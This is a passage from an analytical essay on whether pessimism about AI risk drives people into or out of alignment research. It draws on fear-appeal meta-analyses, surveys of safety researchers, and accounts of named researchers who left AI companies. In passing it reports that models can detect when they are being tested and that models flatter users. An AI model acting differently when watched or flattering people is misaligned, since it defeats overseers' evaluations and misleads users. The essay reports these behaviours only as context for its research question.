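| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 8 comparisons for the main effect | 0.11, not distinguishable from zero | Worked less well; later authors disagree about backfire |
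| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.21 without an efficacy statement; no backfire |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.23 when the message doubted the remedy; no backfire |

The last two results are only partly independent. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and the 2022 analysis added just 15 comparisons to those it took from the earlier one.

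The doubts raised in these experiments were also mild. One message warned that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, but a reader could believe that and still see a good reason to use one. Yudkowsky's "from 0% to 0%", taken literally, gives no such reason to act. The experiments make it unlikely that every gloomy message backfires, but they provide little evidence about messages as hopeless as his.

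### The remedy or one's own ability

People could become discouraged because they doubt the research or because they doubt their own ability, and these doubts call for different responses. A promising result might help someone who thinks alignment research is futile, but it would do little for someone who thinks she isn't clever enough to contribute.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were clearly more effective only when they also said that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference, with an average effect of 0.29 when appeals included this reassurance and 0.31 when they didn't. Yet *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concluded that information about coping matters more than threatening information, and that self-efficacy, people's belief that they can take the action, is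 especially important.

Few experiments can settle this because researchers usually vary the two kinds of efficacy together. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one, from 1987, that varied them separately and measured intentions or behaviour. It tried to persuade women to exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated the effect of the threat in each version:

| Efficacy statements in the message | Effect of the threat (d) |
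|---|---|
| Neither | 1.42 |
| Self-efficacy only | −0.11 |
| Response efficacy only | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.22 |

Fear had the largest effect where the message offered no reassurance, the opposite of what Witte's model predicts. But each figure comes from only 40 women, so chance alone could easily move it by 0.6 in either direction.

Fear appeals that told people the recommended action was difficult had an average effect of only 0.09, which could easily be zero. That average comes from ten comparisons, and in eight of them the message also cast doubt on whether the action would work. The result is therefore weak evidence that telling people they aren't good enough cancels out the motivating effect of alarm.

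*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people's view of the remedy matters. College students' perceptions of the vaccine predicted their intention to get it better than the emotional course of the message did. This doesn't show that the perceptions caused the intention, since students who already plan to get a vaccine may think better of it for that reason.

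The results on self-efficacy are probably the hardest to apply to alignment. Most adults can use a condom or put on sunscreen, so telling them they can adds little. A student who wonders whether she could do original research has a much more serious doubt, and it may be justified. The student who blamed burnout on a culture of never being good enough was describing low self-efficacy, while the forum post that blamed lack of hope described low response efficacy.

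### A doom message tested in 63 countries

Researchers have much less evidence on what people do after a fear appeal than on what they say they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, in an experiment that compared information about tetanus with and without a fear appeal. It found no difference in vaccination rates.

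In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that included a task requiring real effort. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message that described the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

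Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. In the last task, they could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The doom message had very different effects on these outcomes:

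- **Belief:** It had little effect on average. Even the most successful intervention, which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives, raised belief by only 2.3 points out of 100.
- **Policy support:** It reduced support among people who had little or only moderate belief in climate change to begin with.
- **Sharing:** It raised willingness to share the information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.
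- **Tree planting:** It reduced the number of pages people completed.

The last result seems to fit the worry about hopelessness, since the message made people more willing to talk about the problem but less willing to work on it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages about the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also give a simpler explanation. The four interventions that most clearly reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have had less time or patience left for the task.

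The other three interventions give the simpler explanation some support. They included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and an appeal to work together, neither of which sounds hopeless. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting and some still reduced it. The doom message wasn't among the five, so helplessness may have played a part, but this experiment can't show how much.

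The experiment also didn't directly test Witte's model, because it didn't compare the doom message with and without a remedy. A separate intervention about the effectiveness of collective action increased support for climate policies, but no intervention increased tree planting before the adjustment for time. Believing that action works may not be enough to make people put in much effort.

The fall in policy support among people who doubted the threat is the clearest case of backfiring. In Witte's model, people who see little threat should do nothing. Perhaps the doubters felt someone was trying to manipulate them. Some of the machine-learning researchers who rated introductory materials for Gates and Burns also disliked an emphasis on fear. A gloomy message might put off sceptical researchers even if it doesn't discourage those who already accept the danger.

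In a related study, academics predicted how the interventions would affect tree planting among American participants, and did no better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to distrust confident guesses about which warnings will motivate AI researchers, even guesses by people who know the field well.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a 2025 study that compared many strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprint didn't motivate them to change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this approach. Learning their share of a problem doesn't in itself give people a reason to think they can help solve it.

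### What each view predicts for alignment research

In alignment, response efficacy is the belief that research could lower the risk, and self-efficacy is a person's belief that they are good enough to do that research. The invented researchers B and C see the same threat, but only C has much confidence that research could reduce it. Witte's model predicts that B will avoid the subject and that C will probably work on alignment if C also feels capable of it.

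If alarm brings people in, a graver warning should produce more applicants, at least when it says what they can do. The average effects of fear appeals support this, and they remained positive even in messages without a remedy. Rodriguez's appeal to switch careers follows Witte's advice closely, because it combines short timelines with evidence that the fight isn't hopeless. Gates's suggestion to bring researchers concrete problems close to their current work might also help, because people are more likely to feel capable of solving problems they recognise.

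If hopelessness drives people out, raising the threat without raising efficacy should make researchers avoid the problem or quit. The meta-analyses mostly support a weaker claim, that such a warning motivates people less than a hopeful one but more than no warning. However, the hopelessness view mainly concerns whether people stay, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about half as much effect on repeated behaviours (0.21) as on one-time behaviours (0.43). Alarm may therefore do more to get people to apply for a course than to keep them in research for years, though the two groups of experiments could have differed in other ways.

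Avoidance would also be hard to detect in a survey. If B copes with fear by deciding that AI isn't so dangerous, B's stated p(doom) will fall. A survey would then record B as calm and working on something else, but not that B was once terrified.

If the view that pessimists move into policy is right, people who still feel threatened should choose whichever response they think works. A researcher who moves into policy because she has lost confidence in alignment research but thinks a treaty is possible would be dealing with the danger, not just managing her fear. Most fear-appeal experiments give participants only one recommended action, so they can't test this well. Psychologists could test it better by offering people two remedies, casting doubt on one, and counting how many choose the other.

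Witte's examples show how hard it can be to tell the two responses apart. She suggests that people who live beside a nuclear reactor may manage their fear through angry protests, but if protests could close the reactor, they would also reduce the danger. Similarly, people who demonstrate outside AI companies may be coping with fear or trying to prevent a catastrophe. Which they are doing depends partly on whether they expect the protest to work, and an observer may not be able to tell.

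People who think jobs and money matter more than beliefs would expect even a successful message to change intentions much more than the number of researchers. The climate experiment loosely fits this prediction, since sharing was much easier to increase than work on the tree-planting task. But a shortage of places can't explain that result, because every participant was free to plant trees. If anything, it shows that people may fail to follow through even when nobody turns them away.

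Witte's model may also help answer whether pessimists should keep quiet. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people about their own countries' reactors. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted information about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. Witte concluded that officials should have told people what they could do, instead of only playing down the threat. This supports asking people who are pessimistic about alignment to name the work they think would help, as well as giving the odds.

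### From health messages to research careers

In the 2015 meta-analysis, 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students, and the average participant was about 23. That is fairly close to the age of people who apply for fellowships, but most participants were not specialists choosing a career, and their situation was far from that of a researcher with ten years' experience. About four fifths of the samples whose timing is known were measured on the day people received the message, so they don't show whether a student who is eager to join that day will still be eager when applications open.

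Participants also usually received one message, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear. Someone in AI safety may hear pessimistic arguments from friends and colleagues every week for years. Experiments with a single message can't show whether repeated warnings would wear her down or make her used to the danger.

The type of threat also differs. A person who stops smoking protects her own lungs, but a researcher's work contributes only a little to reducing a danger that everyone shares. The closest comparison in the meta-analyses is the environment and other social issues. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for these subjects, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category, with a wide margin of error and no clear difference from other subjects. Fear appeals may be weaker when the audience can't solve the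 problem alone, but these results are too inconsistent to establish that.

Experimenters can also choose what to tell participants about a remedy, whereas alignment researchers base much of their opinion on their own work. A message that research can succeed is unlikely to restore the confidence of someone who has spent three years on an approach that failed. Health campaigners can cite trials showing that a vaccine works, but nobody has comparable evidence that alignment research will succeed in time. An honest recruiter can therefore offer only an estimate, which an experienced researcher may have good reasons to dispute.

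## What surveys of safety researchers show

The four views also differ on whether pessimistic researchers are more likely to leave. The views about hopelessness and policy imply that researchers who have lost faith in alignment research leave it more often than their colleagues. The view about jobs and money implies that pessimists and optimists with equally secure jobs leave at about the same rate.

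Existing surveys provide only part of the evidence needed to test whether pessimism affects who joins, stays in or leaves technical research. In some, researchers gave their views on the risk from AI, and in one, people said whether they had considered leaving.

### Estimates from 2021 and 2026

Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, published answers from 44 people working on long-term risks from AI. He had sent his questions that May to about 117 people, including MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and institutes in Oxford and Berkeley. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

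- **Too little research:** humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research (median answer 20%).
- **Misaligned AI:** AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended (median answer 30%).

Answers about misaligned AI ranged from 2% to 98%, and they differed a lot by employer. The five respondents from MIRI gave 66% to 98%, while the six from OpenAI all gave 30% or less. Respondents may have picked up their colleagues' views, or chosen an employer that already shared theirs.

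The question about too little research is useful because it measures how much respondents think research could help, as well as how much risk they see. Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with one in which humanity had made a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working on safety for 200 years before AGI. The answer is roughly how much the respondent thinks such an effort would reduce the risk. One respondent put the risk from misaligned AI at 90% but the risk from too little research at only 20%, because they thought research was necessary but not sufficient. That respondent is closer to researcher B, while someone at MIRI who gave 98% and 96% is closer to researcher C.

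Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 18 put the risk from misaligned AI at 50% or more, and 13 of those 18 rated the risk from too little research at least half as high. So most of the pessimists who replied thought a big enough research effort would remove much of the danger. That belief may have kept them in the field, or the people who thought otherwise may already have left. But someone who believes that 10,000 people could solve alignment in 200 years can still believe that the actual field has no chance of solving it in ten.

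The answers also provide limited evidence on whether pessimists move into policy. The median estimate of the risk from misaligned AI was 40% among the 27 people who did technical research, and about 17% among the ten who did only governance or strategy research. Excluding MIRI respondents lowers the technical median to 30%. Pessimists therefore don't seem to have been concentrated in governance in 2021, but the governance group was very small, and the survey took place before ChatGPT gave many pessimists more hope in governments.

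One technical researcher, who gave answers of 68% and 63%, said that a few more hours' thought or a change of mood could easily move those answers by tens of percentage points. This makes any link between p(doom) and burnout harder to interpret. If people give higher estimates when they feel low, burned-out researchers will look more pessimistic even if pessimism did not contribute to their burnout.

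Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. He had also overestimated how worried his colleagues were. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one from too little research, but only 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) did so in his survey.

More recent estimates are in the same range. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. One commenter pointed out that people who think the risk is low seldom become leaders in AI safety. People who have given up hope probably seldom attend summits, so the survey could miss people at both extremes.

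### AE Studio's survey in 2024

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 self-described alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong posts such as *Survey for alignment researchers!* and at first donated $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve alignment. Roughly two thirds supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But respondents were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. They also wrongly predicted that most colleagues expected AGI within five years.

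These answers are compatible, because someone can doubt that the field will solve alignment in time and still expect it to make progress. Most of the respondents were alignment pessimists as defined at the start, but they weren't hopeless. Like Bensinger, they overestimated how gloomy others in the field were. Seeing such results might help a researcher who is losing heart partly because she thinks everyone around her has given up, though nobody has tested this.

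The respondents also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a personality trait that involves stress, mood swings and sensitivity to negative emotions. The comparison group came from the paper that validated the personality test and was not matched to the respondents by age or sex. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one, so age and sex could explain some of the difference.

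Personality scores stay fairly stable through life, which suggests that many of these people were prone to worry before they joined the field. Berg and colleagues think sensitivity to negative emotion may help attract people to AI safety. It could also make them more likely to burn out. A worrier might give a high p(doom) and also think about quitting, even if neither causes the other. Anyone who finds that pessimists consider leaving more often would therefore need to check whether the pessimists are also more neurotic. This check matters in practice because personality and moral values together predicted respondents' views on alignment better than chance.

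About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and these leaders were especially optimistic. This measure covered optimism about life in general, not about alignment. Berg and colleagues inferred that good leaders are motivated by a belief that hard work will succeed. The same pattern would appear if gloomier people had also started organisations but given up sooner.

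Readers questioned whether the respondents were typical alignment researchers. One had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that was short of money. This reader took part mainly for the donation and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 donations of $40 each, 37 went to the camp. Another reader expected most respondents to be junior and not fully employed in the field. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, about 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The survey is probably a reasonable guide to the views of young, funded researchers who read LessWrong, but it provides little evidence about senior staff at AI companies.

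### Safety researchers and the wider profession

Safety researchers are much more worried than other AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for a large machine-learning conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four:

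| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gaps are large, but the averages for safety researchers all match multiples of one seventh after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Such a small group, mostly from ERA, the fellowship where Field did the study, can't represent safety researchers as a whole. People who chose a safety fellowship were also likely to think the risk is serious, so the table doesn't show whether their work made them more pessimistic.

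Field also ran a small experiment that bears on the fear appeals in the previous section. He randomly assigned each person one of four passages, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a news article that didn't mention AGI. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid passage didn't clearly raise concern more than the news article. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a big effect.

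*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey, which gives a better picture of the wider profession. In June and July 2024, the researchers emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3.4% of respondents mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

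This is consistent with the earlier survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction at least a 5% chance, because someone can believe that and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because they think it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. The people who chose to answer O'Donovan and colleagues' survey may not be typical either.

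About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Gates also found that people who don't expect AGI rarely worry about aligning it. But 5% is a small minority, so expecting AGI isn't enough to make alignment most researchers' main concern.

If safety researchers come mostly from this worried minority, most of them are already pessimistic when they join, and the average can stay pessimistic even if pessimists leave more often than optimists. A high average p(doom) among safety researchers therefore doesn't show that pessimism makes people more likely to stay.

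### Burnout and thoughts of leaving

Greenberg's 2026 survey comes closest to measuring whether people stay in their field, because it covers thoughts of leaving. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript. Respondents worked on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

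The median respondent reported six different psychological challenges, according to 80,000 Hours' *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026). Among respondents, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt, and 29% hopelessness or depression, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. With about 80 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of around 11 points even if the sample were random.

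Respondents chose these challenges from one list, so the figures allow a rough check of the claim that people in AI safety usually burn out from lack of hope. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression also reported burnout, another 30% of respondents, just over half of those with burnout, reported burnout without hopelessness or depression. If the same people answered the question about leaving, at least 16% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving without reporting hopelessness or depression.

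Hopelessness therefore can't explain most of the burnout in this group, unless many people with little hope for their work didn't choose "hopelessness or depression". The group also includes people working on animal welfare, so the causes of burnout may be different in AI safety alone. The high figure for guilt fits the idea that people wear themselves out because no amount of work feels like enough.

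The survey doesn't show that a high p(doom) caused any of these problems. Greenberg said its main questions covered which challenges people faced, how big they were and what had helped, none of which concerned the probability of catastrophe. Some of the distress may come from insecure work, as the comparison with young academics suggested. Some respondents said starting concrete work had made them less anxious. If that is common, research may protect pessimists from despair, and leaving could make some of them feel worse.

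Having considered leaving is also weak evidence that someone will leave. Some people may think about it for years and stay, while others may take a job elsewhere after one bad week.

### How an average can hide departures

Surveys of people still in a field leave out those who have quit. To illustrate how much this can hide, suppose 100 people join technical research, fifty with a p(doom) of 10% and fifty with a p(doom) of 60%. Over the next few years, 10% of the optimists and 40% of the pessimists leave, and nobody changes their estimate.

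| | Say 10% | Say 60% | Mean p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| Left | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| Stayed | 45 | 30 | 30% |

Pessimists left four times as often as optimists, yet the mean p(doom) among those who stayed was only five points lower than at the start. Someone who surveyed only the 75 who stayed would find that 40% of them still had a p(doom) of 60%, and might easily conclude that pessimism does little harm to retention. This selection effect is called survivorship bias.

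Real surveys would probably not detect the fall. If a much larger field had the same mix of opinions, and someone surveyed 44 people before the departures and another 44 afterwards, chance could move the difference between the two means by about 10 points in either direction. Each survey would need around 200 people to detect a five-point fall. Newcomers could also offset the fall completely, since the mean would return to 35% if 25 people with an average p(doom) of 50% replaced the 25 who left.

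Following the same people over time would work much better. If 20 pessimists and only five optimists left from the original 100, that gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Tracking 100 people could therefore reveal a difference that two surveys of 200 would barely detect.

The median was 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026, but this difference doesn't show who left. Pessimists could have quit, optimists could have joined, or individuals could have become more hopeful. The surveys also asked different questions of different groups.

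### Linking risk estimates to departures

None of the surveys above linked people's risk estimates to their intentions to leave, and no other survey of safety researchers appears to have done so.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Estimate of the risk | Thoughts of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 | Yes | Not reported |
| Berg and colleagues | Early 2024 | About 125 | Only whether research was on track | Not reported |
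| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Only their main worry | Not reported |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Only agreement with statements | Not reported |
| Greenberg | 2026 | About 60–110 per question | Not reported | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back |

Bensinger sent his questions to people who had recently left OpenAI as well as to people still there. But respondents could choose whether to give an affiliation, and the published answers don't show who had left. Even if they did, the people who left OpenAI may have continued their research elsewhere.

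AE Studio's data allow a partial test of whether pessimists leave sooner. If they do, people with more years in the field should be less likely to disagree that alignment research is on track. The company has put the anonymised answers online with the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can compare newer researchers with those involved for longer. About 40% of respondents had been involved for two years or more, so roughly 50 people can be compared with 75 newer ones. The difference would have to be about 18 percentage points to stand out from chance.

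One reader used the online tool to make a similar comparison and found that about 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported pausing AI, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If publishing is a rough sign of having stayed in the field, the difference fits the idea that more pessimistic people leave early.

But departures would have to be extremely uneven to produce the whole gap. Suppose 75% of people support a pause when they join, nobody changes their mind, and 20% of those who don't support one leave before publishing. About two-thirds of the supporters would have to leave before publishing for support among published researchers to fall to 55%. Other things probably explain at least part of the gap. Recent newcomers may be keener on a pause than earlier ones, or people may become less keen as their own research starts to succeed. Support for a pause is also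 only a rough guide to pessimism about alignment, since even an optimist may want one because it would make a good outcome more likely.

The same data could show whether more neurotic respondents are also more pessimistic about alignment research. With about 125 people, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.18 would be hard to tell from chance. A stronger correlation would be a reason to measure personality in future studies of who leaves, but it couldn't show whether neurotic pessimists had already left before AE Studio posted its survey.

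## What people who left say about why

Surveys of current researchers miss people who have already quit, but some of those people have publicly explained why they left. If hopelessness drives researchers out, at least a few of them should write that alignment looked too hard to solve, and if jobs and money matter more, they should write about grants and contracts. They may also have left because they doubted their own ability, distrusted their employer, or wanted to change their lives for reasons that have little to do with AI.

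Where people go next matters as much as why they left. When a safety researcher moves from one AI company to another, newspapers report a resignation, but the researcher hasn't left technical research.

### An independent researcher without a grant

The most detailed account comes from a man in Kagoshima, Japan, who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he calls funding the main requirement, because it makes everything else possible. He worked for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020 with funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then applied to two funds for a grant, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp admitted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on while the camp ran from March to May.

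He appears to have left for lack of money, and he also explains why the money stopped. His results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and he hadn't built strong relationships with people who could have recommended him to the funds. He had only a bachelor's degree, so he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers. He also lived far from where they work, and for family reasons didn't want to move. He needed the results of study and travel to get funding, but making time for them also took money.

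He thought his biggest mistake was trying from the beginning to produce results and get hired. He believed that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning, he would have worked much faster in 2019 and had a better chance of another grant.

He saw that he could take part-time paid work, fill the gaps in his knowledge and try again, but he didn't feel like it. When he wrote software, he could tell whether it worked, whereas in research he always doubted that he was doing anything useful. After four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something fun. A grant would probably have kept him in the field for another year, but perhaps not for ten years.

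Nothing in his account suggests he thought alignment was unsolvable. He told readers not to abandon alignment research, and he still hoped to help reduce existential risk, by either donating part of his income or saving enough to work on it unpaid. Later that year he began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

### Someone who felt they weren't good enough

A former researcher who commented on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* said they were happier after leaving. They considered themselves below the ability level at which people should stay in alignment, and now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They suspected they would have been better off if introductory materials had told people below that level not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it.

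They also complained about the career advice they had read. Someone choosing an ordinary career can find guides to earning good money, enjoying the work and not burning out. They wrote that advice on AI safety careers is also meant to serve the wider project of making AI safe, and they thought this could easily burn people out.

This person doubted themselves, which the fear-appeal research calls low self-efficacy, but didn't say that research was futile. Another reader asked whether the person had stopped because they couldn't get a grant or a job, or because they worried about not being good enough. These reasons are hard to separate, because researchers often learn from a rejected application that other people think their work is weak. That seems to have happened to the researcher in Kagoshima too. Because so few people assess AI safety grants, some of those rejections are probably mistakes,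 and a researcher who takes one as a judgment of their ability may leave for good.

### Leaving a company over safety

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point. He joined Anthropic the same month, according to AI Productivity's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic, Third Senior OpenAI Figure to Make the Switch*, and continued to work on alignment there. This suggests he did not think the research was hopeless.

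Joe Benton made a similar move in late August 2026, from Anthropic's safety team to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes a later post in which he wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". One post isn't a full account of why he left, but he evidently still thought research was worth doing.

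The case of Steven Adler, who had led safety research and programmes at OpenAI, is harder to classify. He left in late 2024 after four years and announced his departure in January 2025. He wrote, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), and added that the faster companies raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. The pace of development frightened him so much that he wondered whether humanity would survive until his retirement. He has since written about AI safety independently.

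Adler's statement is almost a definition of alignment pessimism. But he didn't explicitly give pessimism as his reason for leaving, and he put much of the blame on competition. He argued that even a company that wanted to be responsible would have to speed up if its rivals cut corners. He asked AI companies to be candid about the regulations that could stop this.

Some people who stayed have said nearly the same thing. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour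 and have no reliable way to align them.

Adler, Hubinger and Marks all think nobody knows how to align the systems companies are trying to build. One left his job and the other two stayed, so the belief isn't enough on its own to make someone leave. Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. If he's right, the most worried people at AI companies aren't simply those about to leave. But they have other reasons to stay, including shares that could make them rich.

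### Values and family

Mrinank Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its creation in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied why AI models flatter users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

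When Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he warned in his letter that the world was "in peril" from a set of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for Anthropic, to let values govern actions. He planned to move back to Britain and hoped to study poetry, so he was leaving technical research as well as Anthropic, at least for a time. He was gloomy, but he didn't say he was leaving because alignment was too hard.

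Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the job his favourite so far in *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026. He was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and would start a non-profit there to do alignment research. His departure would also count as a loss in any tally of resignations, even though it created new technical jobs.

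Irving's earlier move into government fits the pessimism views more closely. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. During eight years in industry, he had seen alignment research advance slowly while AI became more capable very quickly. He had also concluded that companies couldn't easily put safety ahead of economic pressure. He told TIME in 2024 that he had decided to work on coordination because alignment research wasn't advancing fast enough.

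Two years later, Irving called part of his reasoning a "bad take". When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need an AI company's models and computing power. He now thinks only some research does, such as work that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the most advanced models. He also thinks safety teams at AI companies tend to use a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, so independent organisations could try others.

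He hasn't become an optimist. He still thinks safety research is too slow, and he expects that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. He also thinks no single approach to alignment is very likely to work, which is why he wants to pursue several. If ten approaches each had a 5% chance of success and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

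Someone can expect each project in the field to fail and still have a good reason to work on one. But if ten projects all depend on the same mistaken assumption, having ten of them helps very little.

### "Not enough time"

Jacob Coxon is the most famous person to have quit an AI company over safety, although he was not a safety researcher. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026.

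He told *TIME*, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because AI progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models had become harder to monitor because they can detect when someone is testing them. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what competition would make it do later.

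In November, Coxon told the news agency AFP why he wasn't planning to do technical work on the problem. He said he would ideally like to do safety research, "but I think there's not enough time for that" (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He thought AI had become a political problem and that only political action would slow the companies down.

Coxon's case is a clear example of pessimism about time keeping someone out of technical research. It concerns joining rather than leaving, because he had no safety research to give up. In the English version of the AFP interview, he says he might work for a non-profit in AI safety research, which seems to contradict what he says next. In the French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he is considering research into forecasting instead, which fits better with his earlier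 plans. In September he had talked about writing independent commentary or joining an auditing or transparency body, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026).

Coxon and Irving both think dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, yet Irving went back to technical research. Irving had led safety research for years and could recruit colleagues to do more of it, whereas Coxon would have been new to the work but had the attention of politicians. Each may have made the better choice given his options.

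Coxon also said that many of the colleagues who stayed agreed that the industry was on a dangerous course, but had accepted that the race would happen anyway. They thought the best they could do was to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. If he understood them correctly, pessimism about the race kept them in their jobs rather than driving them out, though they had lost hope only in stopping everyone else, not in their own work. These colleagues worked at two AI companies, and some may not have done any safety research.

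### Leaving an employer and leaving the field

Sorting the eight people by reason and by next step gives this picture:

| Person | Main reason given | Next step | Left technical safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in Kagoshima (2020) | No grant, and doubts about his usefulness | Looked for software work | Yes |
| Anonymous commenter (2022) | Felt not good enough | Practical machine learning | Yes |
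| Leike (2024) | Distrusted OpenAI's priorities | Joined Anthropic | No |
| Adler (2025) | None explicit, but feared the race | Independent writing on AI safety | Probably |
| Sharma (February 2026) | Values, and several global crises | Hoped to study poetry | Yes, at least for a time |
| Benton (August 2026) | None explicit, but feared the race | Joined METR | No |
| Coxon (September 2026) | Progress too fast and not under control | Commentary or forecasting | Had never worked in it |
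| Irving (2026) | Family | Founding an alignment non-profit | No |

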